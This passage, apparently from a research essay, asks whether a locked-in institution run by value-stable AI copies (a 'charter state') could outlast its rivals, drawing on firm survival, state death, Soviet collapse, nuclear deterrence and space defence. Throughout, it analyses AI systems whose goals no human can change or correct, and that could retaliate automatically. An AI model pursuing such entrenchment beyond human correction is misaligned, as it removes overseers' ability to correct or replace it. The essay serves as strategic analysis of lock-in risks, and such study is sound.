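These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but not prevent it. Suppose two developers have safeguards at level 10, and both have adopted this exception. Neither can lower its safeguards first, so competition between the two does not weaken them. But if a third developer releases a dangerous model with safeguards at level 4, both might drop to 5. The condition about overall risk could stop them, though it becomes easier to meet once the dangerous capability is available elsewhere.

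In 2026 OpenAI began to rewrite its safety framework and expanded its monitoring, after a security breach involving the AI company Hugging Face and signs that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might be Critical at hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing for the new monitoring at about 20%. That September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first Critical model and required stronger safeguards before release. Competition had clearly not stopped OpenAI from accepting a substantial burden.

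Anthropic went further in making its promises depend on its rivals. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set out stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it was certain the model was safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made little sense to keep such a commitment alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

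Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy also states that this had not yet happened, so Anthropic changed its rule because of what it expected its rivals to do.

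Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) wrote that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the company did not lower any safeguards it already had.

The new policy includes commitments that depend on the state of the race. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, unless it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. But if the race is close and some competitor is careless, it promises only to consider a pause. A fixed rule would hurt Anthropic most in this last situation, which resembles the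 position of the charter state.

As with guns in Japan, whether this counts as conversion depends on whether Anthropic's pledge was a final goal or only a means of reducing the danger from AI. People at the time disagreed about how firm the pledge had been. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old policy had clearly read as unconditional, so the move to a conditional one was "massive".

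Nine months later, Anthropic accepted a delay that no rule required. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also planned an experimental 14-day wait before using any model that advances the frontier to do research on more capable models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

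The sacrifice may have been smaller than it sounds, because the company's other research continued. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fast progress.

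Rivals can also push each other towards stricter rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He stands to gain from telling this story, but Anthropic also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy.

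A locked-in AI institution could not rewrite an unconditional promise as Anthropic did, but its founders could include something like OpenAI's exception in its charter from the start. The charter might forbid a weapon until a rival deploys it, and require the institution to publicly confirm that deployment and to use the weapon more cautiously than the rival. This would be harder to abuse than a general exception for emergencies, though a rival might deliberately provoke the institution into using the weapon.

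### Firms without human staff

An AI firm could replace its staff with unaltered copies and so avoid the problem of the eldest son, but this might not make it last much longer. The flat death rate suggests that companies disappear far more often because of takeovers, lost customers and new technology than because of age. An AI firm facing the same 7% yearly risk from these events would have only about one chance in a thousand of lasting a century, however loyal its managers were. A foundation's protection from takeover would extend the firm's life more than having staff who don't age.

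Today's large productivity gaps between firms may not persist once firms rely on AI. They exist partly because people find it hard to copy another firm's know-how. Firms that use the same AI models and copy their best teams might all become about equally efficient, and profit margins could become very thin. A charter that reduced a firm's output by 5% would then be a serious problem, although that loss is small compared with the productivity gaps among today's manufacturers. The firm could offset the loss if it had no shareholders and its rivals had to pay dividends.

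Change might also become much easier. When a newspaper reorganizes, people have to learn new jobs and rebuild their working relationships. An AI firm could avoid most of this by first testing a new structure on some of its copies. The charter state might do this with its procurement office, but its rivals could do the same. They could then change and still be reliable, which would remove much of the advantage that Hannan and Freeman saw in rigidity. The charter might still attract partners who wanted a firm that could not change its purpose.

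Hanson's argument about rot applies more directly to AI firms than to human ones, since an AI firm would consist largely of software. When its systems became too tangled, it could follow the usual remedy and rewrite them from scratch. Carlsberg has replaced its breweries, its staff and most of its methods since Jacobsen's time without giving up his purpose. But that purpose was in a document that people could read and reinterpret, while an AI firm would have to transfer its goals into each new system.

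The record of firms is least useful for judging what happens when a rival uses force. Foundations last partly because courts enforce their charters and protect their property, and no court can do this for a state. Even a company loses that protection when a government turns against it. In 2023 Russia seized control of Carlsberg's Russian breweries, and the Carlsberg Foundation's charter could not prevent it.

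## How rivals have ended or changed closed states

A closed state tries to stop foreign ideas, goods or people from changing its way of life. Rivals have ended or changed such states in four ways. They have conquered some and frightened others into defensive reform, in which a government adopts foreign weapons and methods to stay independent. The rivals' example has also made ruling groups lose faith in their own system, and the rivals' wealth and freedom have drawn people and capital away. Except for conquest, these work only if people inside the state change what they believe or do, and a locked-in AI institution would have replaced many of those people.

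### Competition between states

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. No higher authority protects states, so one that ignores the successful practices of others puts itself in danger. Waltz therefore expected states to grow alike, largely by imitation, since he noticed that states die much less often than firms.

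The sociologist Charles Tilly described how war between rivals changed states in Europe. Rulers needed soldiers and money for war, and to get them they built tax offices and bureaucracies that outlasted the wars. Rulers who failed to do so tended to lose their territory to those who succeeded. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, an average loss of about 0.75% a year, although some disappeared through marriage and inheritance.

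Hendrik Spruyt argued in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) that war alone could not explain why territorial states prevailed in Europe. Late medieval Europe also had city-states such as Venice and leagues of trading towns such as the Hanseatic League, and they could fight too. The league defeated the king of Denmark in 1370. But it had no central authority, so its towns kept different coins, weights and laws, and it struggled to hold them all to a treaty. Kings could make their subjects keep an agreement, and they preferred to deal with other kings. Over time, towns and merchants joined territorial states or copied them.

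On Spruyt's account, the charter state might be an attractive partner, because every copy would honour any agreement the charter allowed. Its neighbours would still have to accept it as a state like their own.

### How often states die

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died about once every three years, when there were roughly a third as many states as today. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

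If the world had about 65 states, the average state had about a one in 195 risk of ending each year. At that rate, a state would have a 60% chance of lasting a century, far better than a typical company's, but less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

The true risk was probably higher outside Europe, because the count depends on which governments qualify as states. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later took over all three. Fazal found that African and Asian countries with only commercial agreements were more likely to die than those that hosted consulates and embassies. *Before Colonization*, by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, covers many states that older lists leave out. Asian Review of Books mentions Herat (1829–1863) and Dagestan (1834–1859). The charter state could end up in Punjab's position if its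 neighbours traded with it but did not regard a government of AI systems as legitimate.

In *State Death in the International System* (2004), Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. If selection worked on states as Waltz's comparison suggests, weak states should have died more often than strong ones. Location mattered more than power. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die, because each rival feared the other would take them first. Poland disappeared in this way between 1772 and 1795, when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it.

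Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, reached a similar conclusion using a much larger set of states, including rebel governments and other unrecognized powers that control territory. He found no relation between a state's strength and whether it died, and states that won conflicts did not last longer. Defeat did raise the risk of death, according to Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, a political scientist who reviewed the book. Gleditsch thinks the findings fit a world governed partly by shared rules better than one governed by power alone.

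In Price's terms, the covariance between strength and survival seems to have been small. Strength may still help a state in any particular war, but powerful states get into more wars and weak ones often find protectors, which could offset that advantage. The charter state might therefore be in less danger from a rival that outgrew it than from lying between two rivals that distrusted each other.

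### Whether conquest is coming back

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990 until an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States did not want their territory. If there were six such deaths in 80 years among an average of 150 states, each state's yearly risk would be one in 2,000. At that rate, a state would have about a 60% chance of lasting a thousand years.

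That figure is unreliable because conquests before 1945 clustered around the great wars, so eighty quiet years are much weaker evidence than they would be if conquests happened independently. The reason the quiet began also matters. Fazal mainly credits a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and then supported. She adds that nuclear weapons made great-power war more frightening, and that trade let countries obtain resources without seizing them.

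Some of these causes might not protect an AI-run state. Modern conquerors have often found it hard to profit from a country whose wealth depends on the skills of people who hate them. A conqueror of the charter state could load its own AI onto the captured computers and restart the factories with far less help from the population.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the most serious challenge to the norm against conquest so far. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it an outlier, because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country, and warns that other powers may follow if Russia keeps some of the land. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) says that the overwhelming majority of UN members rejected Russia's annexations, but that the initial outrage faded. President Trump's talk of acquiring Greenland, Canada, Gaza and the Panama Canal weakened confidence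 in American opposition to conquest. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the legal ban on war has worked remarkably well between great powers, but that selective enforcement has gradually eroded it.

Ukraine has survived as a state, so the war has not added to the number of state deaths. Most of the world's borders are old and undisputed, and neighbours that have gone two decades without a territorial dispute very rarely start one. The norm looks weaker than it did in 2021, but the evidence does not show a return to the nineteenth-century rate of state death.

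While the norm lasts, it also protects badly governed states. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili, who found that fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from worrying about invasion. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself because he did not need a strong army to keep his neighbours out. A charter state that had become inefficient might survive for the same reason.

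States that died have also been more likely to come back than companies that died. About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later returned, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance was an important predictor. Poland returned after more than a century. The charter state might have no such movement behind it, but its founders could hide copies of the AI and the charter. Someone would have to find a copy and give it power again. The restored state would then have exactly the same goals as the old one, which has not been true of any restored human state.

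### Whether states grow weaker with age

Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied the lifespans of 324 premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They applied survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study the risk of death. A state's risk of ending rose steeply during its first 200 years and then levelled off. A few states lasted for millennia. According to the website Resilience, a second database of 291 societies gave similar results.

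Companies, by contrast, face a roughly constant risk. The frailest states, like the frailest firms, tend to disappear first, so a rising average risk means that many individual states must have become more fragile as they aged. The levelling off is harder to interpret, because states may stop becoming more fragile after two centuries, or the weak ones may have disappeared by then.

Historians usually attribute a state's collapse to causes such as conquest, coups and drought, which may hide how the state had weakened with age. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) quotes the archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, who says that such shocks are often only triggers. Whether they bring a society down depends on its internal condition, so a state that falls to an invader at the age of 200 might have repelled the same invader at 50.

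The study does not establish what weakens old states. If the main cause is that privileged families multiply and take more of the revenue, copied AI officials could avoid the problem, since they have no children to provide for. If the cause is soil erosion, an AI government would have to manage its land better than its predecessors did. If old states weaken because they accumulate rules and special cases, as Hanson suspects, the charter state could also weaken with age.

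### Japan's guns and the American ships

Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized the story that Japan suppressed guns until the American fleet arrived. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Japanese historians reject this story, as Enomoto explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018).

Japan's 1588 order to disarm the peasants mentioned guns, but officials mainly wanted to stop villagers from carrying swords, which marked a warrior's rank. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for protecting their crops from animals. In the Matsumoto domain, one of the country's territories, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 the number of guns had risen to 586.

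Japan kept its guns under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603, but largely stopped improving them. The shogunate controlled the main gunsmiths and fought no foreign wars for two centuries. Orders fell, and many of the guns in use were old. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, which a soldier fired with a burning cord.

The arrival of the fleet illustrates what can happen to a state that stops developing because it has no rivals and then suddenly faces some. A charter state that halted its research to keep its values fixed would run the same risk, and it would have rivals from the start. The fleet's arrival is a poor example of conversion, because Japan's rulers had no creed against guns to give up.

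Japan then carried out a successful defensive reform, but the shogunate, the government that had met the fleet, did not survive it. The shogunate bought Western ships and weapons, but so did some of the domains that resented it, and in 1868 those domains overthrew it. The new Meiji government abolished the domains, and in 1876 it banned the former warriors from wearing swords. Japan kept its independence by replacing its ruling institution, an outcome that would be a defeat for the charter state.

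Other governments saw the same danger and had less success. Pseudoerasmus (2014), in *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, lists reforms in the Ottoman empire, Iran, Egypt and China, and finds that only Japan remade its institutions and achieved sustained growth. A review of Peer Vries's book *Averting a Great Divergence* points out that officials across Asia, such as Li Hongzhang in China, also wanted to develop their countries, so a lack of desire does not explain the difference.

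China's size may help explain why it responded to foreign threats less successfully than Japan. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence*, by Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, argues that a foreign threat gives a small state a clear reason to centralize and modernize, but gives a large state conflicting incentives. China had to defend several distant frontiers, which can be a reason to give regional commanders more power. It gradually disintegrated while Japan unified. The charter state, with a quarter of the world's output, might be more like China than Japan, although identical copies of an AI could command distant regions without becoming warlords.

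### The Soviet leaders' loss of faith

In George Orwell's *1984*, a ruling group can fall from power in only four ways: a foreign army conquers it, the masses revolt, a discontented middle group grows strong, or the rulers lose confidence in themselves. The economist Bryan Caplan starts from this list in his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that the Soviet Union fell because its rulers lost confidence in themselves.

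Caplan's main evidence is the timing of reform. Communist rule was very secure under Stalin and Mao, when millions were starving, and reform came when conditions were much better. Caplan concludes that the system was still sustainable, but that new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to keep it. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and let writers describe Stalin's crimes, which demoralized loyal communists. By the 1980s the party could hardly find a healthy veteran of Stalin's time to lead it. In 1985 it chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms got out of control.

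Caplan thinks the contrast with freer countries was probably the most important reason new leaders moderated their policies. The party limited contact with foreigners, but its senior officials travelled, so the people with the most power saw the contrast most clearly.

A regime can avoid this by cutting itself off, as communist Albania did. Caplan calls this the hermit strategy and expects it to work for a few generations. But a hermit state can't borrow foreign ideas, so it falls further behind until its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian state therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to the outside world and falling behind its rivals. The dilemma would disappear under a totalitarian world government, or in a world where all rival states were equally closed.

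This account is persuasive, but Caplan admits that the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as a single data point. The system had also survived decades of comparison with the West. In *The Idea Trap*, Caplan gives luck a larger role. Gorbachev's two predecessors, Andropov and Chernenko, opposed major reform, and both died soon after taking office. If either had lived another ten years, the party might have lasted at least that much longer.

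A 2010 post on Econlib, the economics website, blames the Soviet collapse on pervasive corruption instead, and argues that the Soviet Union could have survived its misuse of capital. Other accounts emphasize slow growth, the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, and nationalism in the republics. The explanations based on corruption and slow growth are compatible with Caplan's, because Soviet leaders saw both problems when they compared their country with the West. The charter state's loyal copies would take no bribes, but slow growth could weaken it, as it could any state.

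Succession may also matter less for ordinary dictatorships than it did for the Soviet Union. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Forethought, suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, which a government of AI systems would also have to deal with.

### People and capital that leave

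Rivals can also weaken a state by offering its people somewhere better to live. Between 1949 and 1961, more than 2.5 million people left East Germany, out of a population of about 18 million, and many of them were young and skilled. The government built the Berlin Wall to stop people leaving, and the wall largely did so for 28 years. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans began leaving that way in large numbers. Others protested at home, and the wall opened within months.

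The departures hurt East Germany because it needed those people to run its hospitals and factories. The charter state would need its human residents much less, because machines would do most of the work and rivals could not attract them with higher wages. It could lose most of its residents and keep its output, and a smaller population might even leave it more to invest. Foreign investors could still withdraw their money, and rivals could refuse to sell it chips.

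An enemy might steal a copy of the state's AI. The state would lose important secrets, but the theft would be unlike a defection because the copy would still act to fulfil the charter. The enemy would have to retrain it before it could be useful as an ally.

### The channels that value-stable AI would close

Loss of faith and much defensive reform depend on people who can change their minds. A value-stable AI in Gorbachev's position could have toured Western supermarkets and concluded only that Western methods of distribution were better. Replacing the human elite with such an AI would remove two of the dangers Orwell described. The rulers could not lose their belief in the system, and copies of the AI would fill the middle ranks from which a rival group might come. A popular revolt would still be possible, but the army would never refuse an order to suppress it.

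A rival could still conquer the state, because even a loyal army can lose to a better-equipped one. The state's economy could also fail. Either could happen without any change in the goals of the state's AI.

Such an AI would also escape much of Caplan's dilemma. The charter state could trade, read foreign research and send its diplomats anywhere without worrying that they would come home sceptical. Openness would do it little harm, so it would not have to fall behind as hermit states like North Korea have. It would lose some of this advantage if its founders were unsure of the AI and made it avoid certain foreign ideas.

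Rivals would also lose the chance that the state's rulers might change their minds. The Soviet leaders let Eastern Europe go in 1989 without a major war because they no longer thought keeping it was worth the bloodshed. No amount of prosperity in neighbouring countries would persuade the charter state to abandon its goals. Neighbours who found it intolerable would have to wait for it to decline, bargain with it or fight it.

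### Whether AI would reform more readily

Human elites often resist reforms that would save their country because the reforms would ruin them personally. Japan's warriors lost their incomes, rank and swords. In China, men who had spent their youth preparing for the imperial examinations had good reason to defend the examinations. An AI official would have no salary or family position to protect. If a different form of government served the charter better, the copies could dissolve their own ministries immediately.

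A locked-in AI institution might also be better informed than past totalitarian states. Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to pass on bad news because it sounds like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Copies of an AI with the same goals would have less reason to hide failures from each other.

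These advantages could be large. Waltz expected states to survive mainly by imitating one another, and the charter state might do this better than any human government. If so, closing off conversion would do it little harm.

Human states can replace a government that is failing, but the charter state is designed to prevent this. When Japan's shogunate proved too slow, other Japanese with different ideas replaced it, and the country survived. If the charter state's AI misjudged a new weapon or economic system, every ministry would probably make the same mistake, and nobody inside could take over and correct it. The state could reduce this danger by keeping advisers with varied training or by listening to its human residents, as long as neither could change the charter.

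Some useful reforms might also threaten the charter itself. For example, a rival could become stronger by giving its AI systems more freedom to redesign themselves. The charter state could copy almost everything about that rival except this freedom. It would probably reform faster than a human elite in most matters, but it might be unable to reform at all in a few important ones.

### Whether closed regimes fall behind

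Economic failure is the slower of the two remaining dangers, and evidence from dictatorships gives some idea of its size. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, 2019), which covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, found that becoming a democracy raised a country's GDP per person by about 20% over the following 25 years, compared with remaining undemocratic. The estimate corrects for the fact that economies often shrink shortly before a dictatorship falls, which would distort a simple comparison.

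This gain is sizeable but mostly happens only once. If all the charter state's rivals became 20% richer and the state did not, its share of world output would fall from 25% to about 22% and then stay there. Its share would reach 1% only if rivals continued to grow faster than the state by the same margin, about 0.7 percentage points a year, and that would take nearly 500 years.

The result may not apply to an AI-run state. Democracies in the study tended to invest more, provide more schooling and healthcare, and suffer less unrest, but schooling and healthcare matter much less when machines do the work. A dictatorship also differs from an institution with fixed goals. Many dictators change course on a whim, while the charter state would be bound by its rules and might be more predictable to investors than some democracies.

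The best-known evidence on AI itself, however, suggests that a government's pursuit of control can help pay for innovation that strengthens its control. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines facial recognition in China. After local unrest, police and other security agencies bought more of the technology, and later protests became less likely. The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more new software, including products for ordinary commercial customers.

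Facial recognition is a favourable case for a dictatorship because the government badly wants it. The government has less reason to support research whose results might embarrass it. The charter state would have a strong interest in better weapons, factories and surveillance, and might keep up with its rivals in all three. It would be more likely to fall behind in research on how an AI's values change, because a discovery there could threaten the charter.

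## Surviving among rivals by defence, deterrence or agreement

Even if the charter state fell behind, it could last a very long time if its rivals were unable to conquer it, were afraid to try, or had agreed to leave it alone. This would not restore its share of world output, but a state that nobody attacks can keep its charter even as that share shrinks, and some charters can be fulfilled with a small share.

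### Three ways to stop competition

Assadi is concerned with the whole world rather than a single state. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen beforehand. He argues that any of three conditions might prevent this:

1. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but have results nobody wants.
2. Independent powers could agree to avoid such practices and enforce the agreement themselves. Assadi calls this strong multilateral coordination.
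3. Defence could become so much easier than attack that each power could ignore what the others were doing.

Coordination without a government sometimes works. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. The fishers themselves watched for cheating. Governments later agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, although nobody could have forced them to.

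If competition is bound to decide the future when all three conditions are absent, then their probabilities set a minimum for the chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts these probabilities at 60%, 70% and 70% should think an evolutionary future at least 29% likely, since 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.29. Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, not to recommend particular figures. To get the minimum below 1% without changing the first two figures, someone would have to be nearly 98% sure of a strong defensive advantage.

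The formula assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. If there is a 10% chance that it does not, the minimum falls to about 26%. The true probability could be much higher than the minimum, because a world government might decide not to restrain competition, or might break up after a million years into states that compete again.

### What the list leaves out

Assadi's formula depends on the claim that nothing except its three conditions could stop competition from deciding the future. But competition might continue without affecting anyone's values. The strategy-stealing argument suggests that some goals don't make an institution less competitive. If an institution has such goals, there is no particular reason to expect competition to take away its charter or its share, even if none of the three conditions holds.

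The formula therefore needs a fourth factor, the probability that values make a lasting difference to who wins. If that probability is 50%, the minimum falls from 29% to about 15%. For someone certain that values make no difference, the minimum would be zero.

The fate of the charter state may also depend little on how the rest of the world develops. Its rivals could form a world government and use it to abolish the charter, which would end both the competition and the state. Or competition could transform every other country while the charter state survived on territory that nobody else wanted. Only a defensive advantage would protect the state whatever its rivals agreed among themselves.

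### How much time a good defence buys

Defence dominance means that holding territory or resources takes much less effort than seizing them. A state can then become far weaker than its rivals without becoming weak enough to conquer.

A simple model shows the limits of this protection. It assumes that the charter state and its rivals spend the same share of output on their forces, and that all the rivals would attack together. The state starts with 25% of world output and grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rivals.

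| Forces an attacker needs, compared with the defender's | State's share when rivals become strong enough | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25% | none |
| 10 times | 9% | 120 years |
| 100 times | 1% | 350 years |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 580 years |

At a gap of ten points, these times would be a tenth as long. A lasting gap would eventually outweigh any fixed advantage, so the state would be permanently safe only if the gap closed or if defence kept improving as fast as the state declined. The state could also outspend its rivals. At a gap of one point, spending 10% of output on its forces while they spent 2% would add about 160 years, minus any time lost because the extra spending slowed its growth.

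Rivals that can attack may not do so unless they think the territory is worth the losses. Ben Garfinkel, whom Guive Assadi quotes, argues that prosperity makes conflict less appealing on balance. A rich neighbour is a bigger prize, but rich people gain less from each extra dollar. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi gives the example of two people with equal wealth. One can attack the other, with a 60% chance of taking everything and a 40% chance of dying. Someone with $1,000 might be tempted, but someone with $1 billion has far more to lose than to gain.

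This may not reassure a state whose rivals are AI institutions. An institution that valued its thousandth factory as much as its first would accept a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling its resources and a 40% chance of losing them all, however rich it was.

### North Korea and the Andaman Islands

North Korea has survived under the same ruling family despite falling far behind its main rival, South Korea, economically. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026), South Korea's central bank put the North's national income in 2025 at 1.8% of the South's and its income per person at 3.6%. By most estimates, the two countries were about equally rich around 1970, so the North's income per person has grown about six percentage points a year more slowly than the South's, on average, for 55 years.

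Assadi uses North Korea to show that a country can have political influence despite a weak economy. He puts its economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's, but it is closer to one fifty-sixth by the latest figures, which makes the contrast with its influence even greater. He attributes that influence to its nuclear weapons and to artillery that could devastate Seoul. But its artillery and its alliance with China had already helped it survive for half a century before it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

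The gap has narrowed slightly in recent years. The South's national income was 59.8 times the North's in 2023 and 58.4 times in 2024, according to KEI's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*, and about 56 times in 2025. The North's economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, while The Korea Times' *Korean economy grows 1% in 2025; Q4 GDP contracts 0.2%* (2026) reports growth of 1% in the South. If both rates continued, the North would still need about 160 years to catch up.

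These figures are uncertain. North Korea publishes no official statistics, so the central bank relies on its own intelligence and trade data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*. Much of the growth comes from the war in Ukraine, since North Korea makes weapons for Russia and has sent about 15,000 combat troops. The charter state might find similar patrons, since rivals that compete with each other may each have a use for it.

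The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life because their islands were hard to reach. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from almost all the good farmland on the major continents, but for thousands of years the farmers had no ships that could reach the most remote islands. Assadi describes this isolation as, in effect, a strong defensive advantage.

The Andaman Islanders' isolation lasted only until others learned to cross the ocean. Britain established a permanent penal colony on the islands in 1858, and disease and violence then killed most of the islanders. The people of North Sentinel Island, one of the Andamans, still live by hunting and gathering, and they drive visitors away with arrows. India could easily occupy the island but instead forbids anyone to approach it.

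The islanders' survival therefore depends on the tolerance of stronger rivals, which is another way to outlast them. A charter state that had become tiny and harmless might last for the same reason. But it would rely on its rivals' values, which they are free to change, and it could not affect the rest of the world.

### AI and nuclear deterrence

A state can deter an attack it could not repel if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to inflict damage that no rival would accept. The number of weapons this takes need not grow in proportion to the rivals' economies, so deterrence protects a declining state much more cheaply than an army does.

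AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping an attacker find the weapons, since it can search satellite images and underwater recordings much faster than people can. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

But a first strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose the charter state has ten missile submarines, and a rival has a 90% chance of destroying each. There would still be a 65% chance that at least one survives to retaliate. If the rival's chance of destroying each one rises to 99%, the chance of a survivor falls to about 10%. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, the rival would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each.

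These figures hold only if the rival's chances against different submarines are independent, and they may not be. A new kind of sensor might reveal all ten at once, and the state might not know that its rival had one. Missile defence could be as sudden a threat. Assadi points out that if only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world with its own.

Defenders can use AI too. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that AI may help states deceive enemy sensors as much as it helps them find targets. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will soon end nuclear deterrence, though they worry about new arms races.

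The effect of AI may depend on how much of it both sides have. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, attackers can benefit at first and defenders later. A few drones can slip through gaps in a border, but once both sides have enough of them, the defender can cover every gap. Similarly, better tools for finding software flaws help attackers until defenders have found and fixed nearly all of them. If this is right, the charter state would be in the most danger during the transition.

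A government of AI systems could also make its threats more believable. A human leader might hesitate to kill millions of people when it was too late to save anyone, whereas an AI might be certain to carry out a fixed instruction to retaliate. But hesitation is sometimes useful. In 1983, a Soviet computer system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

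### Defence in space

Past periods of defence dominance ended when attackers found ways to overcome defences such as castles and trenches. MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that advanced technology could make the defender's advantage permanent, particularly if people settle other star systems. Defence would have to stay dominant until technological maturity, when almost nothing is left to invent and attackers could no longer develop new methods.

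If star systems were easy to defend, whoever held them at the start could keep them indefinitely, so the method of allocating them would matter enormously. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI speeds up technological progress. He estimates that launching small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to every reachable galaxy, might take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours.

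The physical argument for defence is clearest for wars between galaxies. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Beren's Blog on why invasion fleets would fail. The attacker can use equipment at home to get its ships up to speed, but the ships have to carry the fuel to slow down. If each tonne of ship needed nine tonnes of braking fuel, the attacker would have to accelerate ten tonnes to deliver one. A large fleet's engines would also point at the defenders while it slowed down, probably for thousands of years, so everyone would see it coming.

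Projectiles do not need to brake, but they give some warning because they travel more slowly than light. One launched at 90% of the speed of light from a galaxy 2.5 million light years away would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. From a star four light years away, the warning would be a little over five months, or about two weeks if the projectile travelled at 99% of the speed of light. Distance therefore protects galaxies much better than neighbouring stars, and it hardly protects planets in the same solar system.

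In *Colder Wars*, Gwern argues that space favours the attacker. An enemy can approach from any direction and does not need a fleet, because it could push a comet or asteroid towards a planet. At 30 kilometres a second, an object as heavy as Halley's Comet would hit with the energy of about 20 million one-megaton bombs. Breaking it up might not help, since the pieces would still be heading for the planet.

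Gwern also thinks deterrence would fail, because the victim might not know whom to punish. Satellites can trace a nuclear missile to the country that launched it, and fallout can identify the maker of a smuggled bomb. But an attacker in space could use an asteroid from the victim's own solar system, or steal one from a third party. If retaliation is unlikely, each side has a strong reason to strike first.

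He concedes that telescopes and a huge laser on a planet would probably defeat any plausible fleet. He is less sure they would stop an asteroid, because the attacker could put lasers on it too. His argument applies best to people who live on planets, because planets move predictably. A civilization spread over millions of habitats that kept changing course would be much harder to destroy, but the charter state would first have to leave Earth and build those habitats.

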